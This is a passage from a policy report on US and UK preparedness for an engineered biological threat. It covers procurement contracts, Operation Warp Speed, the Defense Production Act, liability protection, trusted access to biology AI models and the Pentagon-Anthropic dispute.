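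AstraZeneca also had a fair reason to avoid a strict promise to deliver. It had agreed to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and nobody had made the vaccine at that scale before. A company that must guarantee delivery will charge more to cover the risk or refuse to sign. Buyers might gain more from contracts that give them weekly production data, name the factories reserved for them, and set how the company must divide its output among customers in a shortage.

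### Development contracts and prizes

Many products need years of work before there is anything to buy. In the United States, most public money for the later stages comes through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which is part of the health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). BARDA works with companies mainly on advanced development and sometimes also buys the product, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026).

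A development contract usually reimburses the company's costs or pays it for reaching agreed milestones, such as finishing a trial. If the drug fails, the government loses what it has paid so far. If the drug works but the disease never appears, the company may have no customers, because hospitals do not buy such treatments before an attack. BARDA can solve this by buying the drug for a stockpile.

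Prizes leave more of the risk with the competitors. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a competition, now worth $150 million, for drugs that work against many viruses in the same family. Nine winners, including universities and companies, will each receive $2.5 million for early work on the families that include dengue and chikungunya. The next stage offers up to $52.5 million for reaching milestones. A drug that worked across a whole family might still work against a virus in it that someone had altered, which would make the drug valuable in a crisis with an unfamiliar agent. But these teams are still looking for promising compounds and are a long way from a medicine.

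### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed combined all three tools. The US health and defence departments launched it in May 2020 and backed six vaccine candidates based on three technologies, so that one failure would not end the programme. The health department announced the following initial contracts.

| Company | Development money | First order | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
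| Pfizer and BioNTech | None from this programme | 100 million doses for $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | Up to $955 million | 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $456 million | 100 million doses for about $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Combined with the order | 100 million doses for $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Combined with the order | 300 million doses for up to $1.2 billion | None |
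| Sanofi and GSK | Combined with the order | 100 million doses for up to $2.1 billion | None |

The first orders came to 800 million doses. Officials deliberately ordered more than enough to give everyone in the country two doses, because they did not know in advance which candidates would succeed and expected some to fail. The orders for the two vaccines that never won US authorisation were worth up to $3.3 billion.

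The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in February 2021 that companies in the programme had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January. That was about 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March, and far below the 300 million that officials had hoped to have by January. Companies struggled with limited factory space, disrupted supplies and a shortage of skilled workers. The government sent military staff to help with quality control at two sites and gave 18 of the companies' supply contracts priority over other customers' orders.

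The first US authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine came less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published in January 2020. Vaccines have typically taken ten years or longer. Funding explains only part of the difference, because earlier research had already saved much of the time. Researchers had spent years on messenger RNA (mRNA), the genetic instructions that some vaccines carry into cells. They had also learned from work on related coronaviruses how to stabilise the spike protein that the vaccines needed to imitate. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, two months before Operation Warp Speed began.

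Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), writing in *The BMJ*, traced at least $31.9 billion of US public spending on mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. Only $337 million of this, about 1%, was spent before the pandemic, while $29.2 billion was spent on buying doses. The later spending would have bought much less without the early investment.

The effect of the later money is clearest in manufacturing. GAO found that development largely followed normal practice, but that companies ran some steps at the same time, such as certain animal studies during human trials. Companies also produced doses before the trial results arrived. Few would have done so at that scale without a buyer, because they would have had to discard the doses if the trial failed. Pfizer is a partial exception because it took no US development money and paid for its own factories, though it had a large US order and BioNTech had German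 government support. The number of months the programme saved can only be estimated, since there is no way to observe 2020 without it.

### Finance under Title III of the Defense Production Act

The programme's shortages included small items as well as vaccines. Laboratories need swabs for testing and vaccinators need syringes, and the government can use Title III to expand production of supplies like these. In April 2020, the Defense Department used it to give Puritan Medical Products $75.5 million for a factory that would raise the company's output from 20 million to 40 million swabs a month.

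Different kinds of government finance divide the risk differently. With a loan, the company owes the money even if demand disappears, but the government loses money if the company goes bankrupt. With a loan guarantee, a private bank lends the money and the government repays the bank if the company can't. With a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy the product, which protects the company if demand falls. With a subsidy, the company doesn't have to repay the money.

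The Congressional Research Service explains that Title III direct purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. The president can waive that rule in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall, and presidents have done so fairly often. The reform bill that a House committee approved in April would remove both the rule and the waiver. It would also add public health emergencies to the Act's definition of national defence, which would make medical uses easier to justify.

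Finance is also restricted to companies in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia and Britain. So it normally could not be used to expand a vaccine plant in India or Germany, even if that were the quickest way to get more doses.

The larger problem is that there may be no money left. Congress has given the Defense Production Act at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 financial year, including $10 billion for the pandemic in 2021. In 2025 it added $1 billion, which officials are spending on energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists projects that could together use about $590 million: $42 million for a gas pipeline, up to $50 million for power lines, up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian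 Cato Institute, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidise industries they favour.

The government can finance a vaccine factory even if it is also financing energy projects, since Congress can provide more money in an emergency, as it did in 2020 and 2021. But a new production line can take many months to build and certify, so money that arrives after an outbreak begins will probably do little to meet the first wave of demand, though it may help with the second.

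### Voluntary agreements among competitors

Some shortages persist because companies don't know what their competitors are doing. Three makers of test kits might all order the same scarce chemical, or all send supplies to one city while another runs out. They could solve this by comparing stocks and dividing up the work, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from dividing markets.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they coordinate under a voluntary agreement. The government sponsors the agreement, and the attorney general must find that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved in a way that restricts competition less. A company sued later has to show that it acted within the agreement, and it loses the defence if it meant to break antitrust law.

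In May 2020, FEMA held a public meeting on a COVID-19 agreement, which took effect on 17 August. FEMA then wrote five plans of action under it, covering protective equipment, test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases such as oxygen.

FEMA called and chaired the meetings, set the agenda and kept records. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission monitored what companies did. Meetings were generally open to the public, but FEMA could close them when companies needed to discuss confidential business information. Participants could share the information a plan required, such as stock levels, production capacity, expected demand and bottlenecks. They normally gave the most sensitive details to FEMA, which could combine them before showing anything to competitors. Joining did not give companies permission to fix prices or to divide customers for their own benefit.

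The agreement gave government and industry a legal way to discuss shortages, and five plans that a later response could copy. It is much harder to show that it led to extra masks or tests, because it began five months after the president declared a national emergency, when high prices and large federal orders had already led manufacturers to expand. The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA thought it might not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act, and that this may have confused other agencies.

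Competitors do not always need such an agreement to work together. In March 2021, Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under an ordinary contract. The government had encouraged the deal, which came with up to about $269 million in federal money to adapt Merck's factories. A deal between two companies on one product is fairly easy to check for antitrust problems. Such an agreement becomes more useful when many competitors need to share information about a whole market.

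A recent case from the weapons industry, though only an analogy, suggests that voluntary agreements can be slow to prepare. In June 2026, President Trump authorised the Pentagon to set up such agreements on munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports an assistant defence secretary as saying he had been working on one since about September. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* also puts the preparation at nine months. Even FEMA's three months would be too long in a fast epidemic, so the health department would do better to negotiate an agreement with makers of tests, drugs and vaccines beforehand and activate it when needed.

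### Protection from lawsuits

A company with money, a factory and an order might still hesitate to release a new vaccine. If millions of people take it within weeks, some will have a very rare side effect, and a few large lawsuits could cost the company more than it earns from the vaccine.

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, lets the health secretary protect companies from most such claims by issuing a declaration that names the threat and the products covered. Manufacturers, distributors, and the people who give the products to patients are then immune from lawsuits over harm from the products' use, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The secretary can issue a declaration before an outbreak if there is a credible risk of a future emergency. The first COVID-19 declaration came in March 2020 and covered products used from 4 February.

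The immunity shifts part of the cost to injured people, who can seek payment from a federal compensation programme. The programme covers only serious injuries, and people normally have one year to apply. By mid-2024, people had filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 products, but the programme had not decided most of them and had found fewer than 100 eligible, according to GAO. Slow compensation is unfair to injured people and could weaken trust in the next vaccine, especially one that people must take on little evidence.

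The Act's definition of "manufacturer" includes suppliers of research tools used to design a protected product, so an AI developer whose model helped design a vaccine could argue that the immunity covers its contribution. It could not make that argument if its model had helped someone make the pathogen, because the Act protects only the use of countermeasures.

### What carries over to an unknown engineered agent

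Buying several candidates at once would make even more sense against an unknown agent than it did in 2020, because nobody would know which approach was likely to work. Contracts should also reserve equipment and trained staff at plants that make mRNA or antibodies, and leave the choice of product until later, because these plants can switch to a new target much faster than those built for a single product.

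Researchers might not have much earlier science to build on. If the agent came from a well-studied family of viruses, they would have some idea which part of it to target. If it was less familiar, or someone had altered it to evade immunity, they might need months to find a target. Extra money can pay for more teams to look, but it can't replace research that should have begun years earlier.

US planning may also favour threats that officials can already name. ASPR says that agencies combine intelligence on adversaries with research on natural outbreaks to list priority threats, and then fund products against them. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the list would not include a pathogen designed after officials wrote it. Funding work on virus families and general manufacturing methods offers some protection against such pathogens.

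Trials could also be slower. Pfizer's main trial included about 43,000 people and had recorded 170 cases of COVID-19 by its final analysis. Those cases came quickly because the virus was spreading widely. If an attack infected a few hundred people and officials contained it, researchers could not measure protection this way, and they could not expose volunteers to a lethal agent. US regulators can sometimes approve a product using animal studies and human safety data, but only if the disease behaves much the same in an animal as it does in people. Without an efficacy trial, an advance purchase contract would have to tie payment to something else, such as an emergency authorisation or a request for delivery.

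The government should fund tests first, because health officials need them to find cases and tell whether the agent is spreading. Companies can usually design a test soon after they receive a genetic sequence. The government could sign contracts now that set a price and oblige test makers to start work when it sends them a sequence. Such a contract would cost far less than reserving a vaccine plant, and if the outbreak stopped early, the government would lose only what it spent on unused kits.

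### US funding and law in late 2026

American health agencies estimate that they need $53.3 billion for the three financial years from 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. Under their plan, released in July, BARDA would receive $33.2 billion of the total, and its budget would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. Funding for the stockpile of emergency drugs, vaccines and supplies would grow from $750 million to more than $2 billion a year. Congress has not agreed to pay for the plan. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document lacked a cohesive plan of action.

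The government has also cut some of the work that gave it a head start in 2020. In August 2025, the health department announced it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections, but many vaccine scientists strongly disagreed. Other vaccine technologies remain, but the first two COVID-19 vaccines authorised in the United States used mRNA. The cancellations also add a political risk that companies will have to consider before accepting another contract.

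Much of the legal basis is temporary. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) announced that on 2 September the president signed a law funding the government until 11 December. The law also extends defence production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends them to the same date. In November, Congress was still working on its spending bills with few working days left, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. A lapse would not affect voluntary agreements or the PREP Act.

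The core powers of the main US law on preparing for health emergencies expired in 2023, which has created uncertainty for companies and medical supply chains, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). BARDA and the stockpile have continued because Congress still funds them each year, but a manufacturer deciding whether to maintain a factory for ten years would want a longer commitment. On 24 November, Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew the law. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

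## Giving responders access to AI models and computing power

Scientists designing a test or vaccine in a crisis may want help from the most capable AI models, but biology is one of the subjects on which developers restrict those models most. A health agency that waited until an outbreak to ask for an exemption could lose days to paperwork.

### What responders might need

A public filter cannot detect a user's intent, so a developer may relax it for vetted users or train a separate model for them. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for research in biology and medicine. OpenAI trained one version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and relies mainly on controlling who can use it to prevent misuse. Fewer refusals make the model more useful to a vaccine team, but also more dangerous if someone steals a vetted scientist's login.

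Responders may also want biological design tools, for example to predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein, but licences can limit who may use them. Google DeepMind released the files for AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, to academics in November 2024 for non-commercial use only, so a drug company could not simply download them in an emergency.

Both kinds of model need computing power, and a crisis could increase everyone's demand at once. In March 2020, the White House, the US Department of Energy and IBM organised a group of computer owners, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and national laboratories, to give COVID-19 researchers free computing time. The group grew to 43 members and supported more than 100 projects, but it depended on volunteers. A government that wants guaranteed access could pay to reserve computing power, much as it pays to reserve factory space.

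Agencies would probably also need the developer's engineers to connect a model to laboratory data and investigate strange answers. If the work involves classified intelligence, those engineers must already have security clearances, which can take months to obtain.

Patient records and classified material also need different protections. A US hospital must normally sign a privacy contract before a company can process identifiable records for it, and classified data must stay on approved systems. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has deployed models at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories and has a deal to distribute them through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work. GovCloud can hold sensitive data but not secret intelligence, so an agency may need two systems and a rule about what can pass between them.

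### Vetting, permitted uses and withdrawal

Trusted access usually starts with a check on the institution. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks whether an organisation does legitimate scientific research with a beneficial purpose, and warns that some applicants may have to wait because the release is limited. Applicants for free use under the *Rosalind Biodefense Program* must also describe their project, security controls and how they will share the results. OpenAI reviews these applications as they arrive but does not promise a decision by a set date.

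That process may suit a year-long research project, but an outbreak team needs an answer the same day. Agencies could have their staff vetted in advance and keep the accounts inactive until an emergency. They would also need a quick way to add people, since a response soon draws in scientists who weren't vetted in advance. An agency could vouch for these scientists and give them accounts that expire after a week or two unless renewed.

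OpenAI's action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), allows government access only for defined tasks and authorised users, and calls for experts to review the model's scientific output. It excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in a presidential order of May 2025. Broadly, this is work that could make a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, with serious consequences for society.

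Responders could have good reasons to request work close to that limit. To judge how long a vaccine will keep working, researchers may want to know which changes in the virus would make it ineffective, but the order's definition also covers research that could undermine immunisation. The access agreement should name someone who can decide borderline requests within hours. Otherwise, a cautious employee at the developer may have to decide what the health agency can study.

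The developer wants records of what users ask the model so that it can spot a stolen account or a dishonest insider, but the agency has to keep patient details and intelligence away from outsiders. To meet both needs, the developer could log account activity and safety alerts while the agency stores the full conversations on its own system. After a serious alert, security-cleared staff from the developer could read the relevant conversations there.

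Under its plan, OpenAI can also narrow or withdraw access "as circumstances change". It needs that power because a compromised account could do a lot of damage. But the plan doesn't guarantee any notice, so a response team could lose access to a model in the middle of its work. A better agreement would let the developer suspend a suspicious account immediately but require it to consult the agency before cutting off everyone else.

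### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced a new body for this kind of work on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The announced funding is "up to £300mn", only a third of which comes from the government.

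| Contributor | Cash | Models and computing power | Staff support |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | None listed | Partnerships with public health, animal health and defence science agencies |
| OpenAI | None listed | £100 million in computing power and model credits, plus trusted access | None listed |
| Anthropic | None listed | Model credits and trusted access, part of a package worth up to £100 million | Dedicated technical support, part of the same package |
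| Google DeepMind | None listed | "Will look to provide" trusted access | Scientists and biosecurity experts for joint research |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI and life-sciences company | None listed | Its AI models for biology | Technical expertise |

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic only as model credits. The Cabinet Office's list is slightly broader but does not show how much of Anthropic's package is staff time. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that, in addition to the lab's £100 million, the government will spend £65 million on monitoring for biological threats and on countermeasures against priority pathogens.

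A credit lets the lab use a company's models without paying, up to a set amount. The lab cannot use it to pay a virologist or buy a DNA sequencer. A credit may also cost the donor much less than its face value. For example, if a developer spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges customers, £100 million of credits would cost it £40 million. The credits are worth £100 million to the lab only if it would otherwise have spent that much on the same models.

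The government's £100 million therefore has to cover most of the ordinary costs of running a research organisation. The Cabinet Office has not said how long the money will last. It also hopes to attract philanthropic funding, which could make the lab less dependent on its corporate donors.

#### Emergency use, independence and ownership

The announcement sets no terms for emergency use. It does not give the UK Health Security Agency, the government's public health body, the right to redirect the lab's staff during an outbreak, or give responders priority access to the donated models. The lab will work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies, and that work may produce such terms. Because the lab will be a separate organisation, ministers would be wise to put these powers in its funding agreement before an emergency.

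The Cabinet Office promises that the lab will be a non-profit with enough autonomy to move quickly, and that it will have a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. It has not said who will appoint the lab's leaders or whether donors can sit on the committee. Donors could gain influence even without a seat, because the lab might hesitate to criticise companies that supply its main tools.

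The announcement also does not address intellectual property. If the lab's scientists use Anthropic's model to find a promising antibody, they will need to know who can patent it and whether a manufacturer can use it in an emergency. OpenAI is contributing through its Rosalind programme, in which it expects participants to license or distribute their work "for maximal public benefit". This principle is useful, but OpenAI has not said whether it will bind the lab. A funding agreement could settle this by guaranteeing emergency licences for anything the lab discovers.

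### The companies' wider programmes

The three AI developers offer the British lab similar help, but their own programmes work differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two routes to using GPT-Rosalind. Developers of defensive tools anywhere in the world can apply for sponsored access, and selected US and allied government teams can use the model for public health and biodefence.

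Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first companies to get sponsored access, is building software that screens DNA orders by predicting what a sequence does, which could help detect AI-redesigned proteins that older software misses. Among the research institutions, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model for protein engineering, and Lawrence Livermore is combining it with simulations and laboratory tests to assess possible countermeasures.

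Google DeepMind's programme relies more on research partnerships. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs with AI, want to prevent misuse of DeepMind's models and help others detect and respond to outbreaks. DeepMind says it has built more than 15 partnerships. That number shows wide interest, but a partnership could be anything from a few meetings to a working product.

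Anthropic's promise of dedicated technical support for the British lab could matter as much as its credits, because a health agency with free access but nobody to set up the model might barely use it. The company has also restricted access to a model in cybersecurity. In April 2026, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies and other organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in cash donations to open-source security groups.

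Glasswing is a cybersecurity precedent that only partly applies to biology. It showed that a developer could withhold a powerful model from the public while letting competitors, including Google and Microsoft, use it for defence. It also showed that finding flaws can be much faster than fixing them. At launch, Anthropic said more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed.

The delay between discovering a fix and putting it to use is likely to be longer in biology than in software. A software company can test a repair on a computer and send it to millions of users within days. A promising antibody has to work in cells, then usually in animals and people, and a factory has to make it. Early access to a model therefore gives biological defenders a smaller head start than it gives programmers.

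### Has access helped in an outbreak?

OpenAI's clearest link to a real outbreak is its work with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development and aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. In May 2026, OpenAI gave CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind for work that included the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, which was then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency 12 days earlier, and there was no licensed vaccine against the strain, as Buntz reports. OpenAI's announcement describes only what CEPI planned to do, so it is evidence that a developer can arrange access during an emergency, but not that the model brought a vaccine closer.

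An older case is better evidence that AI can help. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, used its AI system to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis medicine. US regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. A British trial of 8,156 hospital patients later found that 12% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not. The virus was natural and the AI was very different from today's models, so the case is only an analogy for an engineered threat. Proving that the drug worked also took much longer than identifying it.

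Faster vaccine design may save little time when scientists already know which part of a pathogen to target. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the sequence for their COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. Regulators authorised the vaccine 342 days after the genome's publication. An AI model that designed it instantly would have saved at most two of those days. AI might help much more in finding a target on an unfamiliar biological agent. It might also save time in planning trials or solving manufacturing problems.

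OpenAI's action plan acknowledges that a promising demonstration is not validated progress, and proposes testing the tools in preparedness exercises. An exercise could give two similar teams the same imaginary outbreak, let only one team use the model, and compare how long each takes to produce a test design that works in a laboratory. The results would also show whether using the model had led the team in a wrong direction.

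### Depending on one supplier

A response team that relies on one model takes a risk even if the model is good, because the developer may replace it, change its filters or suffer an outage. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind in April and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October. A newer version may be better on average but worse at the task an agency has tested, so the agency would have to repeat its tests before relying on it.

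A government can also cut off access to AI models, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. An allied country could lose access to a model during its own emergency because of a US decision, and the country might have no legal power to make a foreign developer provide access.

Contracts can reduce these risks. An agency could require the developer to keep a tested version available for a fixed period and give notice of changes. It could also keep a second developer's model ready, and a standard set of questions to check that each model still performs well. The two models should run on different cloud services, since a failure at a shared service could disable both.

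Open-weight models offer more control. An agency can run one on its own computers, keep patient data on site, and use the same version for years. Researchers in poorer countries could use these models without waiting for an American company to approve them. RAND found that several open-weight models roughly matched the leading ones, which makes this option more realistic than before. The agency would still need suitable chips and engineers, and it would have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

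The main objection is that attackers can download the same model. This is a serious reason not to publish a new model with unusual biological abilities, but a much weaker reason to stop a health agency from using a model that is already public, because the agency's use gives attackers nothing new.

A publicly owned model does not have to be open. A government could train one, or buy the right to hold a copy of a commercial model, and run it on secure public computers for vetted staff. Britain already has a publicly funded AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol. UKRI, its public research funding body, is giving two new laboratories about £8 million each in initial funding to look for more efficient and open ways to build AI. The laboratories are general research projects, and their initial funding is far smaller than the £200 million in company commitments to the AI Biosecurity Lab. For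 the next few years, a stored copy of a proven commercial model would probably be a more practical backup than a model the government trains itself, provided staff practise using it before an emergency.

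## Ordering companies to supply goods, services or AI models

Trusted access depends on a developer's consent. If a developer refuses to supply a model, or a factory fills other customers' orders first, US officials can use Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). It lets the government move its order ahead of a company's other work, make a company accept a contract it does not want, or decide how to divide scarce supplies. Agencies use the power to prioritize orders every day, but courts have barely tested the powers to force contracts and divide supplies. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

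The government cannot use the DPA to seize a factory or an AI model. The original Act let it requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

### How a rated order works

Suppose the health department needs a fatty ingredient that protects the genetic material in an mRNA vaccine, and the only large producer has promised its output to cosmetics firms. The department could send the producer a rated order, which the producer must normally accept and fill before its other orders.

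Officials must first connect the order to national defence. The Act defines that term to include homeland security and preparation for civilian emergencies, so a response to a biological attack should qualify. Grabow objects that the definition keeps expanding.

Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service presents these findings as conditions for any use of Title I, but section 101(b) of the Act requires them only for market-wide control. An agency buying one batch of the vaccine ingredient would not need them.

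#### Which department can issue the order

A 2012 executive order divides the president's Title I powers between departments. The health department holds them for health resources, such as drugs, medical devices and the materials needed to make them. The Commerce Department holds them for everything the order does not assign elsewhere, which would probably include computing time and general-purpose AI models. A health official who wanted priority access to a cloud service would therefore need Commerce's authorisation, unless the president delegated the power directly.

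Presidents can change these arrangements quickly. In March 2020, President Trump gave the health secretary authority over medical supplies for COVID-19. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) describes a later change that lets those two departments use certain energy powers independently. Officials could draft a similar order in advance that would let the health department obtain computing time in a biological emergency.

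#### Deadlines and grounds for refusal

A rated order must include its priority rating, the delivery date, a statement of the company's legal duty to comply and an authorised official's signature. Most are rated DO. Orders rated DX, for the most urgent programmes, take priority over DO orders.

Under the Commerce Department's general regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject an order rated DO and ten for one rated DX. An order for emergency preparedness can require an answer within six hours if the hazard has already occurred, as in an outbreak, or within 12 hours if it is imminent, as might be the case with a suspected plot. Both deadlines leave very little time for a small supplier whose lawyers have never seen a rated order. The health department's own regulation, the Health Resources Priorities and Allocations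 System, is similar and also allows emergency deadlines measured in hours.

A company must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, but it has to offer the earliest date it can. It must also reject an order that would interfere with rated work of equal or higher priority that it has already accepted. Under the general regulation, it may refuse for several other reasons unless Commerce directs otherwise:

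- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

A company cannot refuse the order because it could make more profit elsewhere. It can charge its normal price, but it cannot charge the government more or impose harsher terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order.

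#### Other customers

Once a company accepts a rated order, it has to reschedule ordinary work if necessary to meet the delivery date. It also passes the rating to its own suppliers, so a vaccine maker's order for filters or plastic bags gets priority too. This helps when the bottleneck is a small component, but it can cause shortages of unrelated medicines.

In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because its contract manufacturer had to give production slots to COVID-19 vaccines. Supply resumed the following spring. In April 2021, the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials for vaccines. US officials denied that they had banned exports, but priority ratings on US orders required suppliers to serve American vaccine programmes first. In June, the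 administration removed the ratings from supplies for three vaccines that the United States was not yet using.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from liability that results from obeying a rated order, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. Customers whose own orders are delayed therefore generally cannot win damages from the company. Because those customers bear the loss, officials should ask what a production line already makes before they interrupt it.

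#### Penalties and court review

Under the Act, a person who wilfully disobeys can face up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine would mean little to a large company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

A company can ask the department that runs the system for an adjustment or exception and then appeal within the department. It normally has to keep complying while it waits. If it goes to court, it will most likely obey under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. In a fast epidemic, the company might deliver the goods before a judge addresses the main legal question.

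### Three demands on companies

The government's legal position depends on what it wants and which power it uses.

| Demand | Priority | Compelled acceptance | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine ingredients | Strong if the company already makes them | Strong for a regular product, doubtful for a new one | Possible, with extra findings for control of the civilian market |
| Computing time | Strong if the company rents it out | Weaker if the company uses all its computers itself | Could reserve part of a data centre |
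| An AI model with altered restrictions | Covers only faster access to the model as sold | Disputed | The government's broadest argument, but largely untested |

Priority orders work well for standard products. Federal auditors counted more than 2.5 million priority-rated contracts and orders in financial years 2018 to 2024, or over 350,000 a year, according to Haynes Boone. Rozenshtein notes that agencies already use this power to buy software and computer services, so giving a vaccine team priority access to an AI model would be a small legal step. The team would get the model sooner, but with its usual biology filters still in place.

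Forcing a company to accept an order is harder when it has never sold the product. In March 2020, President Trump directed the health secretary to make General Motors accept and prioritise a contract for ventilators. The health department then ordered 30,000 for $489.4 million. General Motors did not normally make ventilators, but it was already working with a company that did, so no court had to decide whether the government could force an unwilling manufacturer to enter a new business.

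The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security hold that the government can order a company to supply an item it does not sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. Baker's narrower reading is also supported by the rule that a company may refuse an order for an item it does not sell, though the Commerce Department can override that refusal.

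Computing time raises a similar question. A cloud company that rents out processors could not easily deny that it supplies computing time, but an AI developer might use its whole data centre to train its own models. If the developer had rented out none of that capacity in the previous two years, it could argue that the computers were only for its own use. Commerce could still direct it to accept the order, and the developer might challenge that direction in court.

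Allocation lets the government decide how to distribute a good or service, regardless of who ordered it first. Officials could divide a scarce vaccine ingredient between several manufacturers, or tell a data-centre operator to reserve some of its capacity for future rated orders. According to Baker, the government has barely used this power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminium. An exception came during COVID-19, when emergency managers could, from April 2020, hold certain exports of masks and gloves while they decided whether to keep them for American use.

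An order reserving computing time would need similar care. If officials took half of a data centre's capacity for a vaccine simulation without checking who was using it, they might slow down a hospital's records system. The order should protect services that patients depend on and require the agency to return capacity it is not using.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest test of these powers against an AI developer concerned military use, so it is only an analogy for a biological crisis. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract included Anthropic's restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

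In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon later argued in court that a supplier able to restrict its model might make it unreliable during an operation.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. He did not make clear whether he wanted the existing model under a new contract or one retrained by Anthropic.

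#### Changed terms and forced retraining

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed the threat the next day. He first considered a demand for Claude without the contractual limits but with the model itself unchanged. The government could argue that it was ordering the same product on different terms. It could also cite the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate.

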